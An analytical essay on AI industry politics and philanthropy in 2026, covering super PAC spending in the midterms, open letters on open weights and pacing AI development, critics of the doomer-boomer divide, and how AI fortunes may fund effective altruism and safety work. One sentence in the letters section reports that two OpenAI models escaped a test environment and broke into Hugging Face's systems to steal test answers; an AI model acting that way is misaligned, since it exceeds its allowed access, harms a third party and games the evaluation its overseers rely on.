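In November 2023 The Economist suggested that commercial self-interest made the leading laboratories ask for rules. In July 2025 its article *Artificially incautious*, subtitled "AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety", argued that self-interest made them ignore their own fears. Each laboratory assumes that its rivals would keep going if it paused, and that whoever first builds a superhuman system will get most of the benefits. A safety measure that slows a model down or makes it more expensive may therefore let a less careful rival take the lead. Musk launched his Grok model only months after calling for a moratorium on such work.

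The article took the danger itself more seriously than the 2023 pieces had. It cited, for example, a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked biologists and professional forecasters when an AI system might match a top team of virologists. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, it had already reached that level.

The article gave some support to the old link between commercial position and caution. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in a report card that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were making meaningful efforts to check their models for large-scale dangers. All three were leaders with proprietary models. Musk's xAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, both later arrivals, had published no such work. But a rich laboratory can afford more testing than a poor one,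 so the report card cannot show whether the leaders did more because they were more worried about the dangers or because they had more money.

### Money in the midterms

The American elections of 2026 were a better test, because donors had to choose sides. In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not co-ordinate with candidates). The network started with $100m, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those who wanted to hold AI back, a method the crypto industry had used in 2024. Joe Lonsdale, one of the founders The Economist had profiled as builders, also backed it.

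Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25m each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5m, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, was on the other side. Anthropic gave it $20m in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Dario Amodei added $1m of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit that received its money from spending it on elections.

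These donations are strong evidence against the commercial explanation. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were both early movers with plenty of money and closed models, so by its logic both should have favoured stricter rules. But OpenAI's president joined the best-known boomer in donating to support lighter rules, while Anthropic and its chief executive donated to support stricter ones.

OpenAI has closer ties to the network than its public position suggests. It maintains that no outside political group speaks for it, and a gift from Brockman is not a gift from the company. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network.

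OpenAI may now gain from a single light national rulebook, while Anthropic, which has built its brand on safety, may gain from rules that burden its rivals. But an account of self-interest that fits both choices equally well could not have predicted either. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) avoids this problem by treating both sides as one small group of companies and investors with a stake in how governments regulate them. It counts more than $180m in their gifts to super PACs and similar groups. That is a reasonable basis for concern about money in politics, but it doesn't explain why the donors disagree.

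The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The accelerationists therefore defeated Bores without getting the policy they wanted, since Lasher's position was close to the safety side's.

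After that Leading the Future went into decline. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations in the third quarter. The investor Ron Conway regretted his gift, and Brockman withheld a further $25m after OpenAI staff objected. The network even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". In November a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost despite the $4.8m the network had spent on her, its largest sum for a competitive race.

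Hashim argues that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulated and that no amount of PAC money could overcome this. The results are consistent with that but do not settle it, because Democrats won Congress that year and most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. The campaign does show that the doomers were no longer on the defensive. Fortune (2026) reports that by late June groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28m and their opponents $22m.

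### Letters from the laboratories

Two open letters in July 2026 tested the other half of the commercial claim, about open and closed models. Microsoft organised the first, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which defends models that anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later. In 2023 The Economist had named Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI among the early winners with an interest in closed models.

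Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which it warned of cyber-attacks and biological attacks but insisted that it had never advocated a ban on open models. Of the early leaders, Anthropic still behaved roughly as The Economist had predicted, while OpenAI and Microsoft had changed their positions.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from people who work at the laboratories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They were particularly worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed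 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list on the first day. In that copy, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. OpenAI's workforce was therefore hardly as boomerish as The Economist had inferred from the 2023 letter.

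A cynic could still say that the leaders were asking for rules to protect their lead. Nolan's sources gave a more innocent reason: a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so it needs a rule that binds everyone. The leaders could have signed the letter for either reason, so it is weak evidence for both. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of motive. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000, an average of about $30,000 each, to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter the network that OpenAI's president was funding. It is hard to see what they stood to gain commercially.

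### Critics of both camps

Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objected to dividing the debate into two sides. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, she pointed out during the crisis that both camps believe we are close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. She disagreed with them, and considered existential risk largely a distraction from the harm AI was already doing to the gig workers who clean up the models' output, to people whom biased systems treat unfairly, and to the environment through its use of water and energy.

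Her forecast has held up poorly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But her point about present harms does not depend on the forecast, because biased software would be just as unfair if superhuman AI were a year away.

Farrell made a similar complaint, more humorously, in December 2023. His essay begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the sciences. Friedrich Hayek later described with some glee how this "religion of the engineers" broke up into feuding sects. Farrell thought AI engineers were splitting in the same way, into one sect that worships progress and has made a saint of Hayek himself, and another that is terrified of godlike machines.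 He traced both sects to science fiction, through Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction.

Farrell found many parallels with religion. Andreessen's manifesto uses the words "we believe" 113 times, like a creed. The rationalists had "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Farrell compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so large. The singer Grimes called for policy to be set by a "Council of Elrond" made up of the heads of AI companies and other people who understand the technology.

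A commenter on Farrell's site made the obvious objection that whether Eliezer Yudkowsky is right does not depend on his being self-taught or having written Harry Potter fan fiction. Vinge's science fiction is likewise no reason to dismiss his ideas, since an idea can start in fiction and turn out to be true. Critics of the argument that a machine might resist its makers need to address how machines would behave.

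Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to rationalists and effective altruists, gave a fuller reply in Asterisk, addressed to Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, who had attacked the same circle of ideas as, among other things, a secular religion. Brennan answered that atheists have long sought purpose in improving this world, and that if working together for a better one counts as religion, religion is fine. Brennan also denied that the worriers resemble Pascal. They expect powerful AI soon and think the danger is substantial, so they are not reorganising their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. The dispute is therefore about facts. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, with or without longtermist philosophy.

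Farrell's essay has no good answer to this, because it explains where the belief came from but hardly discusses whether it is correct. His analogy works better for effective accelerationism, whose founder had embraced the comparison.

Farrell also made the more practical complaint that the quarrel was an "attention-sucking black hole". He cited the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where extinction and AI's transformative promise dominated the main event and other questions were left to a side programme called the AI Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology thinker, organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" to discuss communities, transparency and power.

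Three years later American voters put some of those questions back on the agenda on their own. In the midterms they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They seemed to see no conflict between practical worries about AI and apocalyptic ones. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres and the AI systems that their own makers say will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all".

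## The AI fortunes of 2026 and the movement's new money

Some of the people building AI systems have become extremely rich, and many of them have promised to give away much of the money. On 13 August 2026, three months before Anthropic listed on the stock market, The Economist published *Silicon Valley's AI boom is remaking American charity*. It estimated that about $430bn of AI wealth was destined for good causes. Effective altruism, which had lost its richest donor in 2022, seemed likely to get a good deal of it.

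### Where the $430bn comes from

The Economist estimates that Anthropic's co-founders account for about $110bn of the total. Another $60bn is in the donor-advised funds of Anthropic's employees. These accounts give donors the tax deduction immediately and let the money go to charities later. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's board, holds the remaining $260bn.

The foundation, which holds 60% of the money, does not identify with effective altruism. That leaves at most $170bn from the Anthropic donors, not all of whom are effective altruists. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees who had registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco in February. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI,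 Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, though a tiny part of a company that had 5,300 employees by November.

The figure for OpenAI is the least certain. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the foundation's 26% stake at about $130bn, half of The Economist's $260bn. The Economist's figure implies that OpenAI is worth $1trn, while the lower one implies $500bn. The lower figure looks out of date, because *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) already reported a valuation of $750bn in January. The Economist's figure is plausible, but there is no public market price to check it against.

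### The pledges and the listings since August

Dario Amodei announced in January that he and his six co-founders would each give away 80% of their wealth. He said he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought the rich had an obligation to help prevent it. The pledge has not changed, but its value has risen more than fivefold. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives its value at the last private share price, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives its value at the public offering price.

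| Month in 2026 | Basis for the valuation | Value of the 80% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes's estimate of $3.7bn per founder | $21bn | Fore |
| March | Company worth $380bn | $38bn | Transformer |
| October | Last private share price | $79bn | Sataua |
| November | Offering price of $83 a share | $112bn | Canelakes |

Anthropic sold 980m shares at $83 on 18 November, raising a record $81.3bn. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, giving the company a market value of roughly $1.75trn, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 23 November they had fallen to $87.64.

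The employees' money was also close to The Economist's estimate. TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes cites, estimated that at $95 a share employees had pledged about $23bn of stock and that Anthropic would add $53bn in matching gifts. At the offering price, the total is about $66bn. Adding the founders' $112bn makes $178bn, compared with The Economist's $170bn. Anthropic gives three shares for every one from longer-serving employees and one for every one from newer staff, so an average match of 2.3 to one suggests that about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to the longer-serving group. Weinberg pointed out before the listing, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, that other investors bear the cost of the match.

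In October Anthropic created a Public Benefit Fund, which The Economist could not have counted. The fund holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $74bn on 23 November. Anthropic controls the fund, so it belongs with the OpenAI Foundation rather than with the effective altruists' money.

Charities cannot spend much of this yet. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until next spring. Money in a donor-advised fund can stay there indefinitely, because the law requires no annual payout. The founders would lose little power by keeping their pledges. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each needs to keep only 2% of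 their original stake to have a say in how those votes are cast. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

OpenAI has not listed. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation, and in September Altman told Fortune that he would not rush. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that the company cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors from at least $1.4trn to $1.25trn, because those investors were less keen than it had hoped. Even at the lower valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325bn.

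The collapse of Bankman-Fried's fortune in 2022 raises the question of whether this wealth is sounder. The Economist's article muddled the comparison by calling his victims clients of a hedge fund. They were customers of FTX, an exchange, and only Alameda resembled a hedge fund. Anthropic's shares could lose most of their value too, but the company had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio, a former Future Fund grantee, told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares.

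### What more money would buy

The Economist's article opens with a prediction that the marginal cost of saving a child's life, meaning the cost of saving one more, could soon rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that this would be good news. Donors fund the cheapest ways of saving lives first, so the cost rises only once those have enough money. Suppose $1bn saves 200,000 children at $5,000 each. A second $1bn, at $15,000 each, does a third as much good but still saves another 67,000.

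Berger is right as long as costs rise for that reason. But they could also rise because charities compete for the same few managers and suppliers, in which case donors would pay more for the same work. Some charities are trying to prevent this. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment in a supply chain for the $15 mobile phones its recipients need.

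Coefficient Giving has also begun to spend faster. It has directed more than $8bn since 2014, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1bn because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Kaufman similarly concludes that small donors' gifts will do more good now if their favourite charities are going to receive far more money next year.

A widely read estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, a payments company, suggests that the leading AI firms could add at least $37bn a year to American philanthropy. That is more than four times what Coefficient Giving has ever directed, though only 6% of the $617bn Americans gave in 2025.

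Earlier fortunes are a reason for caution. Rockefeller and Carnegie built large institutions to give theirs away, and Bill Gates did the same for global health. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to move faster because they believe they are living through a time of "extreme peril". Dustin Moskovitz is an encouraging precedent because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, started their foundation around the time Facebook went public instead of waiting for retirement.

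The first gifts have been fairly conventional. In November Anthropic pledged $50m to Bay Area non-profits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, a charity for the poor and a firefighters' toy programme. An effective altruist would have preferred malaria nets. But the gifts came from the company, not its employees, so they are weak evidence of what the employees will do.

### "Exotic moral views"

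The Economist described the new donors as having "exotic moral views". Some of their causes are unusual. Wild Animal Initiative, for example, funds research into wild animal welfare, and its director expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes.

The Trump White House has attacked such views more harshly. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former official there, listed what he called the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. One was a remark by Amodei in 2010 that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". The remark sounds cold, but it doesn't come from a simple count of healthy years, which would rank the infant's death as worse because the infant loses more of them. Anyone dividing a health budget between children and adults has to make this kind of comparison, though most people avoid saying so.

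How far these donors belong to the movement is disputed. Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Yet the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and Stock (2026) notes in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that Dario denies any current affiliation. She also cites a former employee who recalled his interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

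More fundamentally, Stock suspects that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that their own comforts serve the general good. Bankman-Fried's penthouse is evidence for her view. But a donor who has already moved shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back to buy a house.

### Can anyone measure it?

The Economist objects mainly to the spending on AI safety, because nobody can measure whether alignment research prevents extinction. Researchers can compare child deaths in villages with and without malaria nets, but they can't observe what would happen if nobody funded alignment research. This is awkward for a movement that asked donors to give up their favourite causes for ones with better evidence.

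If $1bn spent on malaria saves 200,000 lives, then $1bn of alignment research would match it by cutting the chance of extinction by one in 40,000, counting only the 8bn people now alive. No study could detect so small a change, so direct measurement is hopeless. But the change also seems a modest thing to ask of $1bn, which is why the argument persuades people. If the flood of donations raised the cost of saving a child from $5,000 to $15,000, the required cut would shrink to one in 120,000. AI safety would then look like a better buy, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

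Coefficient Giving's best reply dates from 2016, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued for "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, whose results no trial could have guaranteed in advance.

This is a good defence of betting without proof. Governments pay for arms control on much the same basis, since nobody can count the nuclear wars it has prevented. But people could weigh the Green Revolution's harvests afterwards, whereas a world saved by alignment research may look just like one that was never in danger. Funders can check smaller things, such as whether a technique makes a model deceive its users less often, but experts have to judge whether those improvements would hold in a much more capable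 system. The Economist's objection does mean that donors must rely on experts far more than they do with malaria nets, but it doesn't show that the money is wasted.

### Who pays the inspectors

Many of those experts may soon depend on money from Anthropic's staff. The company's safety policy, revised in February, recommends that outside bodies review the big developers' safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

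This could cause trouble even if nobody gives an improper order, because employees will favour groups whose work seems sensible to them, and groups that want to halt AI development will seem less sensible. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is not proof, since a funder may just think a campaign ineffective, but outsiders cannot easily tell the two reasons apart.

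Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That deals with the suspicion of greed, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic prospers.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving conceded that it provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient, points out that Anthropic's employees could do that, but only if they choose their own grants instead of handing the money to Coefficient.

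Williams (2026) goes further, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Karnofsky's preference for measures that help companies reduce risks but "don't slow them down" lends some support to the first charge. A person can hold that view sincerely even though it is convenient for a company's shareholders.

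But close ties have not made everyone compliant. Anthropic employees accounted for almost half the names on a copy of July's letter asking for the means to slow AI development. Some watchdogs also turn down money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Center for AI Safety and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the laboratories' employees.
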